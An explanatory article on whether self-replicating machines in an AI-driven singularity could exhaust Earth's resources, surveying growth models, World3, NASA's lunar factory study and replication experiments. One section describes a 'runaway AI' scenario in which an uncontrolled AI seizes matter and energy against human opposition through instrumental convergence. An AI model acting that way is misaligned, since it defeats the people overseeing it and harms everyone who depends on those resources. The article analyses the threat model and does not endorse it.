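# Would an AI-driven singularity exhaust the Earth's resources? Self-replicating growth and the rival hypotheses

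## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what comes next. One fear about such a period is that machines able to build more machines without human labour might multiply exponentially and consume the metals, energy, land or living matter on which people depend. This growth would harm people even if nobody intended it to.

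The argument has five steps:

1. Machines become able to copy themselves without human labour.
2. Their number then grows exponentially, or faster.
3. What they consume is finite.
4. Nothing stops them before it runs out.
5. The loss kills or impoverishes people.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier steps are true, the conclusion would have about a 33% chance. The steps also require different kinds of evidence. Engineers can study whether factories could copy themselves, and geologists can estimate how much copper the crust holds, but step 4 requires ruling out every possible brake on growth, including law, cost, choice, war and other shortages. Step 5 is easy to overlook. If the world ran out of cheap copper, people would be poorer but could still eat.

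### Basic concepts

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows at a constant percentage rate, so it doubles in equal intervals. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. It is 23 years at 3 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of the world economy, and one year at 69 per cent. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. The number of machines at the start therefore matters much less than how long their number takes to double. If the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, growth is hyperbolic, and the equation gives an infinite quantity at a finite date.

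Resources come as stocks and flows. A stock, such as copper ore, is a finite amount that can run out, while a flow, such as sunlight, arrives at a limited rate. When consumption of a stock keeps doubling, each doubling period uses about as much as all the earlier periods combined. Half the ore is therefore still in the ground one doubling time before it runs out, and a discovery that doubled the reserves would delay that by only one doubling time. With a flow, growth stops when the machines use everything that arrives, but the same amount arrives the next day. The danger is that the machines displace other uses, since land covered by solar panels grows little wheat. "Exhausting the Earth's resources" can thus mean using up a stock or crowding people out of a flow, and proof of one would not be proof of the other.

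A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a whole set of factories and robots, that can build a working copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, calls it doubtful that individual robots will ever copy themselves, and more plausible that many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, will manage it together. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that such a system can supply. A system that makes 99 per cent of itself still grows only as fast as somebody delivers the remaining 1 per cent, unless it can hold a large stockpile or find a substitute.

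Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. One of the nine is infinite progress in finite time, which few if any writers think plausible. Sandberg complained that the word's mathematical sound had led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Several heads of AI companies declared in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and a person can agree that change is accelerating without believing that any factory can yet copy itself.

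An intelligence explosion is easy to confuse with an industrial explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In this feedback loop, AI systems design better AI systems. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Forethought expects the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly at first, because there is less data for learning physical work and because millions of robots would take years to make, whereas a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once. The two loops can also reinforce each other, since new factories can supply the energy and chips to run more AI.

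An intelligence explosion threatens the Earth's resources only if it sets off an industrial explosion, because better software on existing computers uses up very little of them. Sandberg makes the related point that exponential physical growth must eventually outrun its supplies, even for a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light, while growth in knowledge or culture has no equally obvious limit.

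### Two worries with separate origins

The theory of self-replicating machines began without considering limits on resources. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another as complicated as itself. He imagined an automaton floating in a large container, where it picked up and assembled parts from a "practically unlimited supply". Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field, how his design avoided an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions. The machine carried a tape that described it, which it first read as instructions for building the offspring. It then copied the tape without interpreting it and gave the copy to the offspring.

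Von Neumann also wrote that above a critical size the process "can become explosive", meaning that each automaton could produce others more complex than itself. He was not forecasting swarms of machines, and he did not address how many there would be or what they would run on. As Taylor and Dorin note, he planned to deal with fuel and energy later, but he died in 1957 with only one of his planned models worked out in detail.

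In *Artificial Living Plants*, the mathematician Edward F. Moore (1956) proposed a solar-powered device that would sit on the seashore, extract magnesium and other elements from water, air and sand, and build copies of itself, which its owners would harvest for their materials. Unlike an ordinary factory, which produces goods at a constant rate, the plants would multiply. If they doubled every year, a single plant would have more than a billion successors after 30 years. Left alone, Moore wrote, they "would soon fill up the oceans and the continents".

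Moore treated this as a problem for designers and governments. The plants would need wheels or propellers to move out of one another's shade, because a crowded population would die from lack of light. They might migrate to collecting stations, and states would need international controls over where they grew and who harvested them. Moore, in one of the earliest clear statements of the idea, therefore accepted steps 1 to 3 but thought people would have to prevent step 4, and could. The physicist Freeman Dyson was similarly calm in 1972. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his suggestion that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and leave the collection of minerals from the sea to corals and oysters.

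Some early ideas about machine intelligence came close to this line of thought. In a 1957 lecture in Berlin, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse described a workshop with enough different tools to copy all of them. He suggested that its descendants might make computers and eventually evolve an intelligence better than people at invention. The same year, George Price, later known for his work on evolution, published a story about robots with simple built-in goals, such as finding fuel and staying in repair. The robots work out further goals for themselves and end up torturing and killing their own kind. As Taylor and Dorin describe them, neither the lecture nor the story was about scarcity.

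The statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design still better machines. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In contrast to later warnings, Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Most of the paper deals with meaning, memory and the brain.

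The modern debate about resource limits began with human population and industry. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to track population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources together. When existing trends continued, population and industry in the model outgrew what the planet could support and then collapsed during the twenty-first century. Their growth came from people having children and reinvesting in factories, not from self-copying robots.

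Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, brought the two worries together. It gave one chapter to thinking machines, another to the limits to growth and a third to engines of destruction. What linked them was the assembler, a molecular machine able to build almost anything, including another assembler. In Drexler's illustration, reproduced by Freitas and Merkle, a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators, if the chemicals they were built from lasted. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) took that passage as its starting point and made the first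 attempt to quantify the danger.

The worry about resources was not part of the singularity idea when the word became popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) drew on von Neumann, Good and Drexler and described "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but the runaway was in intelligence. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, held that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, but his comparison was to the way people treat animals, which is a worry about power.

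In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas back together for a general audience in his *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology pose a danger that earlier weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work. For some years afterwards, discussions of runaway replication were mostly about nanotechnology.

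The idea returned in 2025, at the scale of ordinary factories, in a Forethought note that named the industrial explosion. In the note's three stages, AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and finally very small machines take over construction. The note gives several reasons why the speed of this process matters, including that a leading nation could gain a decisive military advantage and that AI could overthrow humanity sooner, but running out of resources is not among them. It later discusses the Earth's capacity as a limit on the number of robots, which might slow the process. The most direct modern descendant of Moore's argument therefore supports steps 1 and 2 at length but offers little for steps 4 and 5, so people still assume the exhaustion claim more often than they argue for it.

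### Three versions of the claim

People who say that self-copying machines will use up the Earth may have any of three scenarios in mind, and an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

In the grey goo scenario, self-replicating nanorobots consume the biosphere. Freitas prefers the term global ecophagy, which he defines as the conversion of the natural environment, including living matter, into copies of such nanorobots. They would not have to be smarter than bacteria, and they would not need an owner or a market. A singularity matters only as a possible source of their design. Step 5 follows almost automatically in this scenario, because the raw material includes people and everything they eat. The case depends on three questions of chemistry and energy, which are whether these nanorobots could exist, how fast they could consume material, and whether anyone would detect their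 heat in time to stop them.

The runaway AI story replaces the mindless device with a capable agent. An AI system that people have failed to control gathers matter and energy because these are useful for almost any goal it might have, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. To take the planet's resources against human opposition, the system must already be able to defeat that opposition, so people would be defeated before resources ran out. Depletion might still be what killed them. But someone persuaded by this story should worry first about control, and would have just as much reason to worry if the Earth had ten times the resources.

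In the third possibility, firms and governments own the machines, the machines do as they are told, and each owner expands because a rival would otherwise pull ahead. Forethought describes incentives of this kind: cheap physical labour could end hunger and give everyone the comforts of the very rich, but it would also supply weapons that rival states would race to build. If growth went on long enough, an ordinary competitive economy run by machines could need more resources than the planet can supply. The harm would come mainly through prices, as people who owned machines outbid those who didn't for land, power and water. People without machines could become destitute while total output was still rising and plenty of ore was left in the ground.

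This story requires no exotic chemistry or hostile AI, so its opening steps are the easiest to believe. Step 4 is the difficulty, because prices in such an economy still rise when something grows scarce, governments can still impose taxes and bans, and the owners need food and a tolerable climate. Anyone who expects the story to end in exhaustion has to explain why none of these would prevent it.

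## How do growth models produce a singularity, and where do resources enter them?

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument concern fast growth and finite supplies, and equations can show how the two interact. Sandberg reviewed more than a dozen models of the singularity, from rough sketches to full models of an economy. Most include no resource that can run out, so they may show how growth could become explosive, but they cannot show that it would exhaust anything.

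### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Let X be the quantity that grows, such as the number of machines, and X′ its increase per year. The exponential equation is

X′ = rX

where r is the growth rate. An economy that reinvests everything it produces also grows in this way, at a rate that depends on what its industries need from one another. The equation has no resource in it, so the growth never stops.

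The logistic equation adds a ceiling, K:

X′ = rX(1 − X/K)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As X approaches K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. X then stays at K, so the model suits a limit set by a flow such as sunlight. It doesn't suit a stock such as ore, because machines that depend on ore would have to decline when it ran out.

In the hyperbolic equation,

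X′ = rX²

the percentage growth rate is rX, so it rises in step with size. This equation has no resource in it either. If X starts at 1, its value after t years is 1/(1 − rt).

In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 3 per cent a year. The logistic quantity has a ceiling of 10.

| Growth | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 33 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
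| Logistic | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 | no meaningful value |

After 20 years the logistic and exponential quantities still differ by only about 2 per cent, so a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. In 1924 Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to world population and projected a maximum of two billion, which the population passed almost immediately (Taagepera 2014, *A world population growth model*).

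The hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite after 33 years and four months. Its first doubling takes 16.7 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. An exponential quantity never becomes infinite in a finite time. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many people who predict a technological singularity have only exponential growth in mind, and so are not predicting a mathematical singularity.

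Sandberg's taxonomy makes the same distinction in more detail. Only one of the nine meanings he lists, infinite progress, requires an equation that reaches infinity. Accelerating change, self-improving technology and an intelligence explosion require growth that is fast or speeding up. The inflexion point is the moment when logistic growth begins to slow. Superintelligence could emerge even from linear growth, if machine ability passed quickly through the narrow range of human ability. The remaining meanings are a prediction horizon, a shift to new forms of organisation, and a "complexity disaster", in which a more connected world yields higher returns but becomes unstable.

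Hyperbolic growth belongs to the family X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is slower than exponential if the exponent φ is below 1 and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg shows how fine the boundary is with the equation X′ = (1 + log X)X, under which X grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes X infinite at a finite date. Historical data are much too rough to tell such equations apart.

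Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how AI might cross that boundary. While human engineers of fixed ability I design AI systems of ability A, A grows exponentially, following A′ = kIA. Once the systems surpass the engineers and design their own successors, A replaces I and the equation becomes A′ = kA². In Kendiukhov's illustration, computing performance doubles every 18 months and people start 100 times more capable than machines. The machines catch up after ten years, and A becomes infinite about two years later. The model has no term for energy, chips or materials. Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits exist but treats them as too distant to matter.

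The feedback might also be weaker than this. Walsh observes that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, a system could improve itself endlessly and never more than double its ability.

### Why an infinite value marks the end of a model

In the worked example, the tenth doubling takes 12 days and the twentieth takes 17 minutes. Nobody can build a factory in 17 minutes, so the growth rate must stop rising in proportion to size before the date when the formula gives an infinite number of machines. After that date, the formula gives negative numbers. The model therefore leaves out something that becomes important as the date approaches, such as construction time or a shortage of materials.

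A model with this flaw can still be useful. Sandberg compares it to the theory of gravity, whose equations also give infinite values in places. Physicists conclude that the theory stops applying there but still use it elsewhere. The economists Hakenes and Irmen instead ruled out any φ above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold forever to describe the present well. That seems right, but it also means a good fit so far is weak evidence about the years just before the predicted date.

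The best-known test uses world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to about two thousand years of population estimates. The curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, presumes this conclusion was a joke. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion.

Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, but the world population's growth rate peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell. The 1960 formula gives 10.9 billion people for 2010, when the actual population was 6.9 billion. Taagepera fitted a similar curve using only the years from 400 to 1900. It matches most estimates for that period to within 5 per cent, but it gives 6.8 billion people for 1970, almost twice the actual 3.7 billion, and an infinite population for 1980.

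### Kremer's model of people, ideas and land

Kremer's model explains why population might have grown hyperbolically in the first place. Output, Y, is

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Kremer takes one assumption from the economist Thomas Malthus: population adjusts until income per person returns to a fixed level, so better technology produces more people and not richer ones. He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everybody can use the invention. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the assumptions gives

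p′/p = gp/(1 − α)

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic equation again.

Kremer tested this prediction on 37 population estimates that reach back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. If that relationship had continued, the population would have grown from three billion in 1960 to infinity by about 2023. Kremer also found that, among regions that had no contact with one another, technology advanced faster in those with more land and therefore more people at the start.

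Land is the only natural resource in the model, and Kremer fixes its quantity, T, at 1, so growth never uses it up. Land limits how many people a given technology can feed, and every invention raises the limit. Other models of hyperbolic population growth also have a limit that rises with technology. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* gives the example of foraging, which could not support more than about 10 million people worldwide, so the population could not grow beyond that until people found other ways to produce food.

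Kremer explained the recent slowdown by assuming that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. In his model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise and families become smaller. He attributes the slowdown to this rather than to overpopulation or environmental collapse. The one long episode of hyperbolic growth on record thus ended without exhausting the Earth. This is limited reassurance about machines, because the link between higher incomes and smaller families does not apply to them. Their owners might choose to build fewer of them, but the history of human birth rates is no evidence that they would.

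### Hanson's model of workers that firms can copy

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used standard economic tools to ask what would happen if firms could manufacture workers. His production equation is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

A is again technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. L is labour, the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The human population grows slowly, but machine workers can multiply as fast as investors are willing to pay for them.

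Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, that the human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and that general technology improves by 1 per cent a year. While intelligent machines are too expensive to employ, the model economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. When they become cheap enough to replace people, labour becomes a manufactured good whose price falls with the price of computers. Growth then rises to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If a small part of the work remains exclusively human, with an exponent of 0.05 instead of the original 0.25, output doubles every 27 months.

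The copied workers soon reach a Malthusian limit. With these figures, their number doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker halves every two years. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, but people who kept a fixed share of the capital could grow rich very quickly. This matches the competitive version of the exhaustion claim.

Yet no stock of resources runs down in Hanson's model. Scarcity enters only through the exponents, which add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent. This can slow growth but cannot reverse it. In a variant where technology improves with experience, the results are so sensitive to the exponents that they are poor forecasts. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, with the difference going to machine labour, shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Lowering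 the exponent on human labour to 0.24 removes any steady rate, so growth accelerates without limit.

Hanson also studied the long record of economic growth, and read it differently from the hyperbolic models. Sandberg reports that Hanson could fit estimates of past world output better with a series of exponential eras, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before. On this reading, growth would next jump to another exponential rate rather than approach infinity. Hanson's projection gave a median date of about 2025 for an economy that doubles every one to two years. At its present growth rate, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double.

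The main result has support beyond Hanson's equations. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a later review of the economic literature, concludes that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research alone might not. This supports the view that an industrial explosion matters more for resources than an intelligence explosion alone. But neither Kremer's model nor Hanson's includes a resource that shrinks with use, so neither can predict depletion as it stands.

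### Models in which something can run out

Taagepera added such a resource to a population model in 1979. With its terms rearranged, the equation that Sandberg gives for population, P, is

P′ = kP(1 − P/Pmax), where Pmax = f T^q × R/(R + C)

Here T is technology, R is the remaining stock of non-renewable resources, and f, q and C are constants. The rate k rises with technology towards a maximum. This is a logistic equation whose ceiling, Pmax, rises with technology and falls with depletion. While R is much larger than C, the fraction R/(R + C) is close to 1 and scarcity has little effect. When R has fallen to C, the ceiling is half as high as it would be without scarcity.

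The model's last two equations describe technology and resource use per person. Technology improves faster as population rises, until the population is so large that extra people no longer speed up invention. Resource use per person increases with technology at first. In one version of the model it later falls, because advanced societies recycle most of their materials, and in another it only levels off.

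Growth begins hyperbolically, and the outcome then depends on the order of events:

- If resources become scarce first, population levels off and probably declines afterwards.
- If recycling takes hold first, or resource use per person stops rising, hyperbolic growth continues until either scarcity or the saturation of invention intervenes.
- If invention saturates first and resources remain, population still grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite at a finite date.

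Recycling therefore delays depletion in this model but does not necessarily prevent it. Sandberg adds that the change from one pattern to another can be very quick. Applying the model to self-copying factories would require estimates, which the equations don't provide, of how soon the factories could recycle most of their materials and how fast they would use up ore before then.

A simpler model that includes resources gives a milder outcome. In *A global model of population-resource interaction*, Badger (2003) used one equation for population and one for resources. When Badger fitted the equations to twentieth-century data, the modelled population peaked and then declined while resources fell to a minimum, and both eventually settled slightly above their lowest levels.

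In his 2014 paper Taagepera replaced the stock of resources with a fixed ceiling that he linked to the Earth's land area. Population in this model levels off near 10.2 billion. Growth slows late and abruptly because improving technology keeps raising the number of people the Earth can support until the final limit is close. Population took 120 years to climb from 10 to 25 per cent of the ceiling but takes only 26 to climb from 75 to 90 per cent, whereas a logistic curve takes equal time for both. If machine growth followed the same pattern, its past course would give little warning of the limit.

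#### Cities and the need for faster innovation

Cities offer a chance to measure increasing returns directly. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities in the United States, China and Europe and found that many of their properties follow the rule

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is population, Y is the quantity of interest and Y₀ is a constant. For wages, patents and economic output, β is mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. At a value of 1.15, a city with twice as many people produces about 2.2 times as much. For roads, electrical cables and petrol stations β is near 0.8, so large cities need fewer of them per person.

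The growth equation follows from a simple budget. A city spends its resources on upkeep, at a cost of R per person per year, and on growth, at a cost of E for each new person:

N′ = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs the whole budget and growth levels off, as it does in an animal. If β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the outcome depends on whether the population exceeds a threshold, (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)). Above the threshold, output exceeds upkeep by a growing margin, and N becomes infinite at a finite date. Below it, upkeep requires more than the city produces, and the population collapses.

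Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city would run short of resources before its modelled population became infinite, and would then collapse unless a major innovation reset the growth equation with new constants. Each new cycle starts from a larger population and leaves less time before the next crisis, so innovations must arrive at ever shorter intervals to keep growth going. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that a city of one million has at most about 50 years before a crisis. With β at 1.15, a city of ten million has about 35. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* extends the idea to whole civilisations.

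But the resource limit comes from the accompanying argument, not the equation. If the constants stay the same, a city above the threshold only moves further above it. Collapse requires output per person to fall or upkeep to rise, and the equation contains no stock that could run out and cause either. The data on wages and patents support increasing returns but do not test whether scarcity turns growth into collapse.

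*Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize* (Musso, Rybski and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about the link between size and growth. It covers 99 countries from 1975 to 2025 and the United States from 1850 to 2020. In less urbanised countries, cities of more than a million people grew 7.3 per cent faster than the national average. In more urbanised countries, they grew at the average rate. The study measured population, not economic output, so large cities may still be more productive, but in more urbanised countries any such advantage no longer makes them grow faster than small ones.

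#### World3

The best-known result of World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, is overshoot, in which growth passes the level that the Earth can support and decline follows. Logistic growth slows as it nears its ceiling, but in World3 growth can continue for decades before industry's depletion of resources or its buildup of long-lived pollution does serious harm.

When the modellers let historical trends continue, resource depletion halted industrial growth and caused a collapse. With double the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Exceptionally rapid technological progress prevented collapse, although its rising cost eventually reduced industrial output. Population and welfare stabilised only when the modellers assumed a change in social priorities as well. A larger stock of ore may therefore only allow growth to continue until it meets another limit.

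Some early critics of World3 complained that small changes in a few numbers could turn growth into collapse, and the economist William Nordhaus argued that the model lacked a basis in data and underestimated innovation. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) defends the model and cites later comparisons with real trends. Those comparisons have not yet settled which scenario the world is following. Turner found in 2008 that data from 1970 to 2000 were closest to the scenario in which historical trends continue. Herrington, using data up to 2020, found the closest match with the doubled-resources and rapid-technology scenarios, only one of which ends in collapse.

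Guliyeva and colleagues also made an early attempt to add AI to the model. They assumed that a share of industrial output goes to AI, and converted this spending into carbon emissions and electronic waste, which they added to the model's stock of pollution. Pollution peaked later and 4 per cent higher than in the standard scenario, and was 45 per cent higher in 2100. The 45 per cent figure is so large partly because pollution is falling by then in both scenarios, so the same gap is a larger percentage.

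The direction of the result was never in doubt, since the researchers had only added a source of pollution. They present the work as a proof of concept and warn that their numbers for AI could be wrong by a factor of ten. The experiment shows what dirtier computing would do in World3, but not what would happen if machines built more machines. Modelling that would require changes to resource depletion, land use, labour productivity and industrial output, which the researchers left unchanged.

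### The limit set by the speed of light

Expansion into space would add resources, but geometry rules out endless exponential growth there too. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a volume of

4πc³t³/3

where c is the speed of light. Sandberg concludes that physical growth must eventually slow to the pace of t³ or less. The percentage growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. If every machine needs some minimum amount of matter, a machine population that grows at any constant rate will sooner or later need more than the sphere contains.

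Even an enormous supply postpones that date surprisingly little. If the machines start with one unit of matter and the sphere holds a billion times t³ units after t years, machines that grow by 3 per cent a year outgrow the supply after about 1,400 years. Machines that double every year outgrow it after 47 years, by which time they could have travelled at most 47 light years from home.

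## How close are machines to copying themselves?

Models such as Hanson's take step 1 for granted by assuming that firms can manufacture workers. Whether real machines could do this depends on closure. Engineers and academics at a 1980 NASA summer study worked out what closure involves and published their results as *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), in a volume edited by Freitas and Gilbreath.

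To copy itself, a system must supply every kind of material, part, energy and control it needs. It must also make enough of each part quickly enough.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

For materials, the team asked how much lunar soil a factory would have to dig up to make a copy of itself. They defined an extraction ratio for each element n:

Rₙ = Oₙ/(EₙIₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machines, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93 per cent. Iron makes up about 13 per cent of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so machines that were half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million, so machines that were 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kg.

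If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the hardest one to obtain determines how much soil it needs. A factory designed around 18 elements could supply all its materials from 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. One that used the 84 elements American industry used in the 1970s would need 2,984 kg. Yet either factory could supply 90 per cent of its materials from no more than 14 kg. The problem is milder on Earth, where miners can dig copper from rich deposits.

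Parts are harder, because any machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list requires, on average, m further parts that are not yet on it. The list never ends if m is 1 or more, but if m is 0.9, it ends at ten times its original length. The NASA team argued that a complete list must exist, because the world's machines include those that make all the others, but they did not know how small a self-sufficient set could be.

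Earlier designs for space factories, which were not meant to replicate, had achieved 90 to 96 per cent closure. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

A system that can make 95 per cent of its own mass is therefore further from independence than it sounds. Imagine a 100-ton factory that can copy itself in a year but has to import 5 tons of chips and other electronics for each copy. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, and the next doubling requires 5,120 tons of imports. If the supplier still ships only 5 tons a year, growth slows to one factory a year. A stockpile big enough for a thousand factories would last about ten doublings. To become independent, the system would also have to copy the chip factory and the suppliers of that factory's pure chemicals, lenses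 and machine tools. These additions could easily outweigh the rest of the system.

### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory, roughly the weight four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Once unpacked, it would form a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would melt the ground into slabs of basalt, and mining robots would bring soil to a chemical plant. Other sections would cast and cut parts, make electronics and assemble machines, under a roof of solar cells that grew with the factory.

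People would supply the seed and perhaps the last 5 to 10 per cent of the materials for each copy. They might also run the factory, since the team thought operators could control it remotely from Earth.

The team assumed that the seed could copy itself in a working year by making 100 tons of its own components. They chose that period as a trial value and checked whether rough estimates for each subsystem were consistent with it. The estimates put the seed's total mass at 63 to 146 tons and its power needs at 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts, compared with the planned 100 tons and 1.7 megawatts. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* described a rival scenario in which a 37-ton lunar installation would copy its main equipment in 90 days. Such different figures suggest that people knew little about how long copying would take.

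The study's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year. After 20 calendar years there would be 512 factories if each worked only on its own copy, or about 12,000 if all of them worked together on each new one. About three billion factories would cover the Moon. Crowding could slow growth long before that, because a factory surrounded by others has no room to build next to itself. Unless materials could be moved past the inner factories to the edge, the number of factories would soon grow only with the square of time.

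The team concluded that self-replication was credible and that engineers could begin a laboratory demonstration at once. They proposed four phases:

- **Phase A:** a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and gives it a copy of its program. The copy must then do the same.
- **Phase B:** the robot also assembles other useful products from supplied parts.
- **Phase C:** the robot receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and must make every part, including those of the machines that make parts.
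- **Phase D:** the system starts from soil and ore.

*Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980) sets out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration. Most demonstrations since then have been at or below the level of Phase A.

### What researchers have copied so far

Von Neumann warned that replication becomes trivial if the supplied parts are complicated enough. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The significance of any demonstration therefore depends mainly on how much of the copy already existed.

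*RepRap – the replicating rapid prototyper* (Jones, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011) describes a 3D printer that could make about half the parts for another printer, not counting nuts, bolts and other fasteners. Adrian Bowyer's group at the University of Bath began developing it in 2005. The printer made its parts from plastic that people supplied, and people also bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and put the new printer together. The paper estimates that people built about 4,500 of the printers in two and a half years, so a partial replicator can spread quickly when enough people want to help build it.

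Zykov, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University worked on assembly instead. *Self-reproducing machines* (2005) describes their robots, made of 10-centimetre cubes that could swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. A tower of four cubes built a second tower in about two and a half minutes. But the robot copied only the arrangement of the cubes, since each cube came with its own motor and controller, and the researchers placed new cubes at fixed feeding points.

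Xenobots are clumps of living cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues reported in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021) that these clumps could swim around a dish and push loose frog cells into piles. The larger piles developed into new swimming clumps within about five days. The process usually stopped after a generation or two, although a computer search found a Pac-Man-like shape that lasted for up to four. The researchers had to supply fresh cells from frog embryos for each round. Because the xenobots did not make cells from raw materials, the experiment provides little evidence about whether devices could copy themselves using materials from the natural environment.

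Software is much easier to copy. Freitas and Zachary (1981) noted that programmers had already written self-copying programs in many languages. Such programs can multiply quickly because the computer supplies everything a copy needs. The copies therefore compete with other software for computing capacity and the money to pay for it, rather than for ore or land.

### Robots in robot factories in 2026

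Companies have been announcing robots that build robots for more than 45 years. In 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc said it would open a factory where robots made other robots with almost no human intervention. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company planned to employ 100 supervisory staff at first and 200 within five years, less than a tenth of the usual workforce for the same output. Even if such a plant needed no staff, people would still have to mine its metals and make its chips.

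The Chinese company UBTECH opened a similar plant in Liuzhou in September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoid robots a year. A finished robot should leave the line every ten minutes, though each one may take longer than that to build. At ten-minute intervals, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year.

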